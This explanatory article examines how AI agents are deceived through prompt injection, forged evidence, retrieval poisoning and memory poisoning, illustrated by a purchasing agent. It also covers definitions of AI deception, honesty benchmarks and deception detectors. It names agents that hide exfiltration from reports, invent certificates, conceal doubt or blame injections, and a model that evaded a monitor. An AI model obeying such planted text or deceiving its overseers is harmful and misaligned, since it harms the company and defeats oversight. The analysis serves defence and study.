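# Deceived AI agents: how adversaries plant false beliefs in an agent's reasoning and memory, and the defences

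## How an agent takes in information, and where an adversary can interfere

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, email or code. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text from everything written so far. After training, an agent therefore learns about its task mostly from text, much of which comes from people it does not work for, such as website owners, email senders and the makers of other software. Anyone who controls some of that text can try to make the agent act on a falsehood. If they succeed, the deceived agent may do damage while appearing to carry out its task normally.

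An agent's principals are the parties it should serve and obey, normally the user and the company that deploys it. Suppose a facilities manager at a mid-sized company asks a purchasing agent to find a supplier for 300 office chairs at no more than €150 each, place the order and pay the invoice. The agent can search the web, read and send email, look things up in the company's files and make bank transfers. Economists already study such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact directly on behalf of human principals (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025). Here the principals are the manager and the company. The suppliers are not principals, but they will write much of what the agent reads.

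### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles the text for the model and operates the tools. A purchasing agent can work the same way.

1. The harness gathers the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's request into the context, which is all the text the model has in front of it at one step.
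2. The model processes the context and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example a web search for chair suppliers.
3. The harness runs the search and appends the results to the context.
4. The model processes the longer context and produces its next request: open a supplier's page, email for a quote, transfer money.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the manager instead of a tool request.

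An agent's context grows as it works on a task. In Codex, the harness resends the whole history unchanged with every call to the model, adding new content at the end. A false delivery date that the agent reads early on is therefore still in the context when the agent makes a payment, and the agent may have drawn several intermediate conclusions from it by then.

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the full history with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. This discards information, which may include the origin of a claim. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the instructions for such summaries typically do not require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. A summary can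 therefore keep the delivery date but omit that it came from a sales page.

### One stream of text

Developers label the parts of a context. Bolin lists four roles in descending order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and tool results have their own label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that, by convention, an agent should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. If a supplier's web page says a deposit is due tonight, the agent should learn only that the supplier wants a deposit by then.

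The model receives the labels and everything else as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. A malicious tool result can therefore imitate the labels, as *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out. An attacker may not even need to imitate them, because the style of a text can count for more than its label. Ye and colleagues built classifiers that read, from a model's internal activity, which role a passage registers as. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% in the four open models they tested, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters.

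In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains prompt injection by contrasting language models with databases. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so programmers can guarantee that it never runs a customer's surname as a command. A language model doesn't make this distinction and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could command the switch by whistling. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to move the signals to a separate channel.

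Prompt injection exploits the missing separation. The term dates from 2022 and refers to text that an outside party places in material the agent reads, and that the agent obeys as if it came from a principal. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also emphasises that the instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. For the purchasing agent, the hidden line might be in a PDF invoice. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider can get it to use privileges the outsider lacks, in this case access to the company's bank account.

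Delimiters around outside text and warnings in the standing instructions help somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue mathematically that no amount of training can supply a guarantee. Part of their argument concerns an observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the source was trusted or untrusted, each being equally likely. The best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

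½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong one time in twenty.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "pay" starts out with the same numerical representation in the manager's request and in a stranger's email. For deeper layers, where the model has mixed in position and surrounding words, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than prove it, citing the success of known attacks. Under this assumption, which seems reasonable, the theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but it leaves open how rare failures could become. It does not apply where the design enforces a separation, for example when a program outside the model decides which payments may go through.

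Even a perfect barrier against injected commands would leave the purchasing agent open to lies. The security property that Pant and colleagues define allows an agent's decisions to depend on what untrusted text means. It has to, because an agent that ignored the content of quotes could not compare them. A quote with no injected command can still claim a fire-safety certificate the supplier does not hold. Such a claim is false evidence, meaning untrue content in pages, documents or tool results that leads the agent to a wrong conclusion. In practice, attackers mix the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to manipulate people, and detecting them becomes the same problem as detecting a lie.

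### Documents and memory

The purchasing agent also needs information that is not on the web, such as old contracts, purchasing rules and the list of approved suppliers. The company keeps these in a document store, which the agent consults by retrieval. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that roughly captures its topic. It converts each question in the same way, then pastes the passages with the closest numbers into the agent's context. This matching does not test whether a passage is true, so a false passage about chair warranties matches a question about them as well as a true one does. Its author can improve the match by using the words a buyer would use.

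Developers add search and retrieval because a model that relies on training alone can invent a price or a contract clause, and it has no information newer than its training data. Retrieved documents make such inventions rarer, but the answer then depends on whoever wrote the documents. An adversary can plant a price that favours them, unlike a price the model invents by mistake, which favours nobody in particular. The planted price also comes with a source, so it looks better supported than a guess.

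Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues warn in *AI Agent Traps* (Google DeepMind, SSRN, March 2026) that an agent drawing on a contaminated data store will treat fabricated statements as verifiable facts. To plant those statements, an adversary may only need to publish a page that automated scrapers collect or upload a file to a shared wiki.

Long-term memory carries information from one session to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading, which agents need because one context window is far too small to hold all that has happened and all they have learned. Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of content: facts (the company takes deliveries on Mondays), experience (what worked in the last chair purchase) and procedures (the steps for paying a foreign supplier). An agent may write an entry when it reads text instructing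 it to, when it follows standing instructions to save whatever seems useful, when compaction is under way, or when it turns a finished job into a reusable procedure.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the cycle into two formulas. Before session *t* the system retrieves notes:

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, *x*ₜ is the new request, and ρ is the search method that selects the notes *c*ₜ. The harness adds these notes to the request before the model starts work. After the session the system updates its memory:

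*M*ₜ = U(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The record τₜ covers the whole session, including tool results, and U stands for any extracting, rewriting and merging that the memory system does. An outsider with no access to the memory *M* can still send the agent an email. When the agent reads the email, it becomes part of τₜ, and U may add a sentence from it to *M*.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Without memory, an agent that falls for it may leak one invoice. With memory, it may store the supposed preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. The stored note may contain no sign of where it came from. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of where information came from and who handled it, and agents treat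 what they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

### Where an adversary can write, and what can be false

Yang and colleagues, Dash and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues all assume much the same adversary: someone who controls outside content that the agent reads, but cannot alter the company's instructions, the manager's messages or the memory store directly. That still leaves several openings in the purchasing agent's work:

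- Web pages that a search returns. Each supplier writes its own, and anyone can set up a review site.
- Emails and attachments, including the quotes and the invoice itself.
- The document store, wherever staff file material from outside, such as a supplier's brochure.
- Answers from outside services, for instance a credit-check tool that another company runs.
- Long-term memory, which the outsider reaches only through what the agent itself writes there.

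An adversary with more patience could also plant text in the data on which a developer trains the model.

An adversary can use the same opening to plant different kinds of falsehood. A dishonest quote for 300 chairs, for example, could falsify any of four things, and the defences differ for each.

| What the adversary falsifies | What the quote might contain | Nearest classes in *AI Agent Traps* |
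|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking, and in what situation | A paragraph that passes for an order from the finance department, or that presents the purchase as a trial run without real money | Content injection, behavioural control, part of semantic manipulation |
| The evidence | A fire-safety certificate that the supplier does not hold | Cognitive state, where the false document sits in a retrieval store |
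| The standards of judgement | Advice that professional buyers rank suppliers by length of warranty, the one point on which this supplier wins | Semantic manipulation |
| The memory | A passing remark that the company has already approved this supplier, which the agent saves for next time | Cognitive state |

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the agent's operation they target. Content injection traps target perception by hiding commands where software reads and people do not look, such as the underlying code of a web page. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning through slanted wording and framing. Cognitive state traps target memory and learning. Behavioural control traps target action, for example with explicit commands to send out private data. Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to one another. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to target the person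 supervising it.

The four falsehoods match the trap categories of Franklin and colleagues only loosely. Franklin and colleagues group fabricated documents in a retrieval store with planted memories, since both can outlast a session. The four falsehoods are sorted by what is false, so a forged certificate falls under evidence wherever the agent finds it. Systemic and human-in-the-loop traps have no row in the table because they mostly concern what happens beyond the first agent, and some require no falsehood. For example, competing sales agents can use a genuine pricing pattern as a signal to settle on higher prices.

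Researchers also know more about some of the six classes than others. Franklin and colleagues describe certain content injection and behavioural control traps as better understood. They consider systemic and human-in-the-loop traps more theoretical, and expect them to emerge as economies of agents grow. They don't say which group semantic manipulation and cognitive state traps belong to, though they cite many experiments on both. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes a stronger claim that Franklin made on X, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. That may be true of laboratory demonstrations, but the evidence for some types is thin. For attacks on the human supervisor, Franklin and colleagues cite one incident report, in which AI summaries repeated ransomware commands as if they were a fix, and argue that injected text could make agents insert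 phishing links into their answers.

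## The agent that deceives and the agent that is deceived

A purchasing agent tells the manager that a supplier's chairs have a valid fire-safety certificate when they do not. The supplier may have forged a certificate that the agent took for genuine, or the agent may have found no certificate and claimed there was one because the manager was impatient to order. The manager reads the same sentence in both cases. To tell whether the agent was deceived or was deceiving the manager, we need a definition of deception that accounts for how the agent came to write that sentence.

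### Three conditions

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt gave such a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A party S deceives a party T about a claim φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition uses behavioural tests for belief and intention, so it requires no view on whether machines have minds. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for acting, meaning that it would be just as content to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

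With the forged certificate, the supplier is S and the agent is T. The supplier forges the document to get the order, and would not have done so if the order had been certain. The agent orders the chairs because it believes they are certified, and would not have ordered them if it had known they were not. The supplier knows the truth, so it deceives the agent. When the agent then reports to the manager, the agent is S. It reports in order to get the purchase approved, and the manager ends up with a false belief, but the agent shares that belief, so it has misled the manager without deceiving them. An agent that had found no certificate and invented one would meet all the conditions.

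Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, then an opponent sees the move and decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller defends because this scores 2, while a retreat would draw an attack and score 1. The opponent spares a signaller that defends because that signaller is strong nine times in ten.

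Whenever the signaller is weak, it deceives the opponent by defending. The signaller knows it is weak, but the opponent acts as if the signaller were strong and would attack if it saw the weakness. The signaller defends to prevent that attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the signaller would retreat and score 3.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of a game. They expect this to become intractable for larger problems. An investigator with a real purchasing agent can test only a sample of settings, for example by replaying the task with a plainly invalid certificate to see whether the agent still orders.

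Other researchers leave intention out. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts a notion of functional deception from research on animal signals, because ascribing intent to AI systems is difficult and may remain so. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, defines a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Because this definition depends on what the sender believes, an agent that passes on a forgery in good faith is not a deceiver. Definitions with and without intention disagree about agents that mislead by habit, since a misleading behaviour that training has rewarded can count as functional deception even when the agent is not trying to create a false belief.

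### Lies, mistakes and hallucinations

Deceiving someone differs from lying to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if nobody believes it or it turns out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his guards that the comrade is in the cemetery, and they find him there.

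An attempt to mislead counts as deception only if it succeeds, but it doesn't need a false statement. A supplier can truthfully write that a laboratory has tested its chairs for fire safety and leave out that the chairs failed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a game character built to deceive used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. A monitor that looks only for false statements would miss nearly all of that character's deception.

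The traditional definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person. The encyclopedia says that one cannot lie to robots, goldfish or dogs. On this view, a supplier that sends a purchasing agent a forged certificate does not lie to the agent. It can, however, lie to the manager through the agent, just as a customer can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. Deception is broader than lying, since anything that can have beliefs can be deceived.

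An honest mistake can also leave someone with a false belief. Some philosophers call this deceiving, but many use the word only for intentional cases and call the others misleading. Ward and colleagues follow the narrower usage. Starace and colleagues, who adapt their definition to algorithms, explicitly exclude errors, hallucinations and outputs that the algorithm treats as true.

A model that invents a price or a contract clause is usually said to hallucinate. It has not been deceived, because no adversary is involved. It is less clear whether the model is deceiving the user, because an invention may just happen to please them. Chen and colleagues suggest three observable signs that a falsehood has become a strategy: it grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

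### Hard cases

In the simplest case, the agent sincerely repeats a planted falsehood. The supplier deceives the agent and, through it, the manager, but the agent deceives nobody, because it believes what it reports. This is true even if the report sounds confident and does a lot of damage.

An injected command can also order the agent to hide something. Suppose that text in an invoice, posing as a message from the finance department, tells the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address and leave this out of its report. The agent obeys, and the manager believes it only processed an invoice. The attacker has deceived the agent about who is speaking, but the agent knows what it sent, so whether it deceives the manager depends on its intention. The test is what the agent would have done if the manager were certain not to interfere. If it would have reported the email, it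 left the email out to keep the manager from knowing, and it is both deceived and deceptive. If it would still have left the email out, it was only following an order about what belongs in a report, and the attacker deceived the manager through the agent.

Sometimes a principal orders an agent to mislead. A furniture shop could instruct its sales agent to tell every buyer that only a few chairs are left, although the warehouse is full. The shop deceives the buyer. The sales agent's context contains the true stock figures and no planted falsehood. It does not believe its own claim, so its part in the deception again depends on whether it acts to hurry the buyer or only repeats what it was told to say. Starace and colleagues assess intent at the level of design, which attributes it to whoever built the system to have this effect. If the buyer is a purchasing agent that orders in haste, that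 agent is deceived, and the sales agent may be deceptive.

An agent that doubts what it reports is harder to classify. Suppose the purchasing agent notices that the certificate number is a digit short, but reports without comment that the chairs are certified. The traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false, and this agent is only unsure. The philosopher Thomas Carson's version requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who has no idea what condition a bridge is in, but convinces a woman that it is safe when it is dangerous. Under the definition used by Ward and colleagues, which adopts this weaker requirement, the agent deceives the manager if it hides its doubt to get the order approved, but not if it mentions the missing digit. The supplier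 may not have deceived the unsure agent, but if the agent hides its doubt, the forgery still reaches the manager.

An agent may also blame an injection for its own choice. Suppose it skipped the certificate check to save steps but, when the manager asks, says it was following instructions on a web page. If it does not believe this, it is deceiving the manager, and no outsider has deceived anyone. Finding such instructions on the page would not clear the agent, because they may not have influenced it. An investigator can replay the task many times without the page. If the agent skips the check just as often, the page was probably not the cause. Even then, the agent may have believed its excuse, because a model can be wrong about why it did something.

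### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

In all these cases, we need to know what the agent believed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025, *The MASK Benchmark*) built a test that elicits the belief first. They call a model accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. They argue that many earlier "honesty" tests measured accuracy, so a model could look more honest simply by knowing more.

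MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are held back to detect models that have merely adapted to the public ones. Each centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers put the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, and record its statement S. They also ask about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief B, and inconsistent ones as no belief. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, after which a program compares the values:

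- S ≠ B counts as a lie.
- B ≠ T, where T is the truth, counts as an inaccuracy.
- An evasive reply under pressure counts as neither honest nor a lie.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these rates are out of date. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

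When people labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated labels matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. As a second check, the researchers followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure to lie, and the model's own account of whether it had lied matched the label in 83.6% of the clear cases. The test mostly misses deception by silence. In a LessWrong post on *The MASK Benchmark*, the team explains that it marks lies of omission as evasion, although such omissions also manipulate what a user believes. An agent that leaves the outgoing email out of its report could therefore be marked as evasive rather than lying.

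A planted belief interferes with the comparison. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that present new evidence, since a model may reasonably revise its beliefs in response. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one category of MASK that works differently, in which the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell a false story. No belief question follows because the facts are already in the context.

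Suppose a manufacturer recalled a chair in 2021, the model learned this in training, and an adversary's page denies the recall. If a tester applied MASK's method without excluding such pages, the result would depend on where the page appeared.

| Where the false page appears | Belief on record | Statement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the neutral questions and the pressured task | No recall | No recall | Honest, inaccurate | The agent sincerely repeats a falsehood |
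| Only in the pressured task | Recall | No recall | Lie | The page changed the agent's mind, and it is sincere |
| In the neutral questions and the pressured task | No recall | Recall | Lie, inaccurate | The agent tries to mislead and happens to tell the truth |
| In the instructions, as a supplied fact | No recall (assumed) | Recall | Lie | The agent rejects the page and tells the truth |

So the method can wrongly classify a deceived agent as lying if the testers ask for its belief in a different context from its statement. If they ask in the same context, the method correctly classifies the agent as honest, and only the comparison with T shows that something is wrong. The testers know T because they chose the question, but the manager, who asked the agent to find out whether the chair had been recalled, does not know it.

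### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

A deception detector would flag an agent's deception while the agent is working. A common proposal is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and labels them honest or deceptive. To show that a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that researchers do not yet have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

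Many apparent examples of deception may be reflexes. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues discuss a harder example from earlier research, a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned this to get past the monitor or just acquired a habit, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

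Another doubt is that MASK may count some role-play as lying. In one scenario the model is a secret service agent who must reassure the president about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. When told to stop role-playing, the model almost always returned to its own identity. Smith and colleagues concede that asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may itself make it suspicious.

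The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. A tester who knows the model is Gemini would label its later claim to be Qwen a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, and telling it only to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was deceived rather than lying, and a detector trained on the example would learn to treat a false belief as a lie.

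They also examine ways around these problems. Researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model openly plans to deceive in its written reasoning, but a detector that does well on these examples may only recognise deception that the model spells out. Researchers can also train a model on fictional documents to give it a known false belief. This doesn't always work, especially for implausible claims, so they still have to check what the model believes. Agents may offer better evidence than chatbots because their actions can contradict their words. If a purchasing agent assures the manager that a delivery is safe while reserving chairs from a second supplier in case it fails, the agent probably doesn't believe its own assurance.

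### Whether a lie detector could notice a sincere error

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a good forgery. The purchasing agent could receive exactly the same certificate file whether the laboratory issued it or the supplier forged it. The text in the context would be identical in both cases, so the model's internal computations would be identical too, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words. A detector that sees only the model and its context therefore cannot systematically flag the forged certificate without also flagging the genuine one.

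Most forgeries are less perfect than that. The certificate number may be a digit short, or the claim may contradict something the model learned in training. This conflict could leave traces in the model's activations that a probe might detect. Smith and colleagues imagine an internal feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever produced them. But such a feature could only reflect what the model represents as true. If it did respond to the forged certificate as false, this would suggest that the agent had some sense of the problem, and so was closer to an agent that hides a doubt than to one that is sincerely wrong.

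A monitor with better information can catch the error, for example by looking up the certificate number in the laboratory's register. This is fact-checking, and it works equally well whether the agent is lying or mistaken. Smith and colleagues make the related point that a model may be wrong about events after its knowledge cutoff, and that a detector of statements the model knows to be false should not be expected to catch such errors. Passing a lie detector shows at most that the agent believes what it says. A manager who treats the result as confirmation of the certificate is worse off than one without a detector.

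### Why the distinction matters, and an objection

If the company orders 300 uncertified chairs at €150 each, it loses €45,000 whether the supplier fooled the agent or the agent fooled the manager. For some purposes, then, it isn't worth the effort to distinguish the two cases. Requiring a second person to approve large payments limits the loss in both. The manager also needs to check important claims in both, because the decision has to be made before anyone can investigate.

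The difference matters when the company tries to prevent a repeat. If an outsider planted the falsehood, the cause is something the agent read. Investigators can look for it in the log of the agent's searches, emails and memory entries, and the remedy is to block the source, correct what the agent has stored, and check such claims independently in future. If the agent misled the manager on its own, the cause lies in its training or instructions. Investigators then have to look for a mismatch between what the agent knew and what it reported, and the remedy is to retrain the agent, change its instructions or withdraw it.

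Confusing a deceptive agent with a deceived one leads to the wrong fix. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two older Llama 2 models by about 9 and 12 points with a simple instruction to be honest. The same instruction would correct little in an agent that already reports what it believes, and might only make it pass on the supplier's forgery more faithfully. Conversely, blocking the supplier's website would not stop an agent that invents certificates to please an impatient manager.

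A deceived agent's own account is also more useful than a deceiving agent's. A deceived agent has no reason to hide where it read about the certificate, so it makes sense to ask it first, although it may misremember. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception partly because an agent that deceives strategically might actively undermine the tests meant to expose it. If an injected command has told the agent to conceal its actions, the company has to make both repairs and should trust the log over the agent's account.

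### How security lists classify the two

Security teams often organise their work around lists of common risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such lists for software, released one for agents in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists ten risks, four of which relate most directly to deception.

| Entry | What it covers | The agent's usual role |
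|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Outside content redirects the agent, for instance through hidden prompts | Deceived, if it mistakes who is speaking |
| ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's behaviour long after the first contact | Deceived |
| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | Either |
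| ASI10, Rogue Agents | Agents show misalignment, concealment and self-directed action | Deceptive or compromised |

The forged certificate fits best under ASI06. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes that entry as covering attempts to plant false knowledge in document stores, memory or the context. ASI09 concerns the person who trusts the agent, and applies whether or not the agent believes its own explanation.

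ASI10 comes closest to the deceptive agent, but it is broader. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as covering agents that are "compromised or misaligned" and act maliciously while appearing legitimate. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the entry concerns how an agent behaves once it has diverged from its task, not the intrusion that may have caused the divergence. Prompt injection can start that divergence, but the entry also covers agents that pursue hidden goals of their own. An agent that obeys the false finance department and hides the outgoing email therefore belongs under ASI01 for how the attack began and ASI10 for what followed.

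This suits a security team during an incident, when the team has to stop the agent before finding out why it misbehaved. It is less suited to counting how often agents deceive people of their own accord, because a tally of ASI10 incidents would include both agents with hidden aims and agents that an outsider had taken over. Someone would have to check the logs to separate them.

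## When an agent can be said to hold a false belief

Researchers judge whether a language model believes a claim by checking whether it asserts the claim, acts on it across different tasks, and represents it as true in its internal activations. These criteria can give conflicting results for the same agent. For example, a purchasing agent might report that chairs are certified and order them, while its activations suggest that it represents the certificate as false.

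### Assertion, action and representation

The easiest way to test whether an agent believes something is to ask it, which requires no special tools. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes up the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's behavioural criterion, under which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that claim or text that agrees with it. But a model playing a furniture salesman will also insist that its chairs are certified, so its consistent answers may come from the role rather than from a belief.

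Smith and colleagues set a more demanding test. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. If the purchasing agent believes the certificate, it should order the chairs and record them as compliant with fire rules. An agent that is only repeating a phrase from the supplier's website might write "certified" in its report and leave the compliance form blank.

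Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such predictions succeed. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, captured the model's degree of belief in each case, and described each decision *j* by

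logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(*z*) is ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), the logarithm of the odds. The constant αⱼ helps set how sure the model must be before it acts, and βⱼ, always positive, sets how sharply it switches between not acting and acting. If a model's answers are inconsistent with one another, no single *z* can explain them all.

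In the most capable models, a single number, *z*, predicted behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers, then did the reverse. Their predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models scored much lower. In the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking works well when the model has no reason to misreport. However, these were all one-off decisions, and a purchasing agent makes many in sequence.

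Other researchers look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to output. Such a marker has to meet four requirements to a reasonable degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters the model should know about.
- Coherence: it gives matching verdicts on rephrased sentences and opposite verdicts on negated ones.
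- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: it guides what the model does.

Some early probes failed on coherence. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in their training examples.

Even a good probe doesn't by itself show that a model believes a claim, because a model can represent a claim without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that there is something wrong with believing a falsehood but not with imagining one. For example, a model drafting an advertisement for certified chairs may represent the chairs as certified without believing that they are.

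For deceived agents, action is the most useful of the three criteria because the agent's actions cause the damage. Its assertions and activations help explain those actions, for instance by revealing doubt.

### The objection that models only continue text

Some critics think it is a mistake to say that these agents have beliefs. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein, wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". In 2021, Bender and colleagues had called such models "stochastic parrots". In their view, a model recombines words without understanding them, so truth does not constrain what it produces. A forged certificate would then only make the purchasing agent more likely to produce the word "certified", without giving it a false belief.

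Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise learn to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that qualifies as a belief. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models that work through problems step by step.

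Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the experimental techniques for measuring them may be unreliable. If so, most published claims about a model's confidence could be false even if the model does have a degree of confidence. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

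The behavioural test that Ward and colleagues use for belief avoids most of this dispute. In practice, the company that bought the chairs needs to know whether one correction will fix all the behaviour that depends on the falsehood. If the order, the compliance record and the report all depend on something like a single degree of belief, showing the agent that the certificate is forged should change all three. If these outputs are only loosely connected, the company has to check each one.

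### Claims in the context and claims in the weights

A model can follow a claim because it is in the context, or because training has fixed it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that don't change between conversations. A forged certificate in the context affects one run of the agent, while a false claim in the weights can affect every run for every customer.

Runs of the same model can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which piece of reasoning the model started from. A purchasing agent that happens to reason its way to trusting a supplier may therefore keep trusting it, while another copy with the same documents remains wary.

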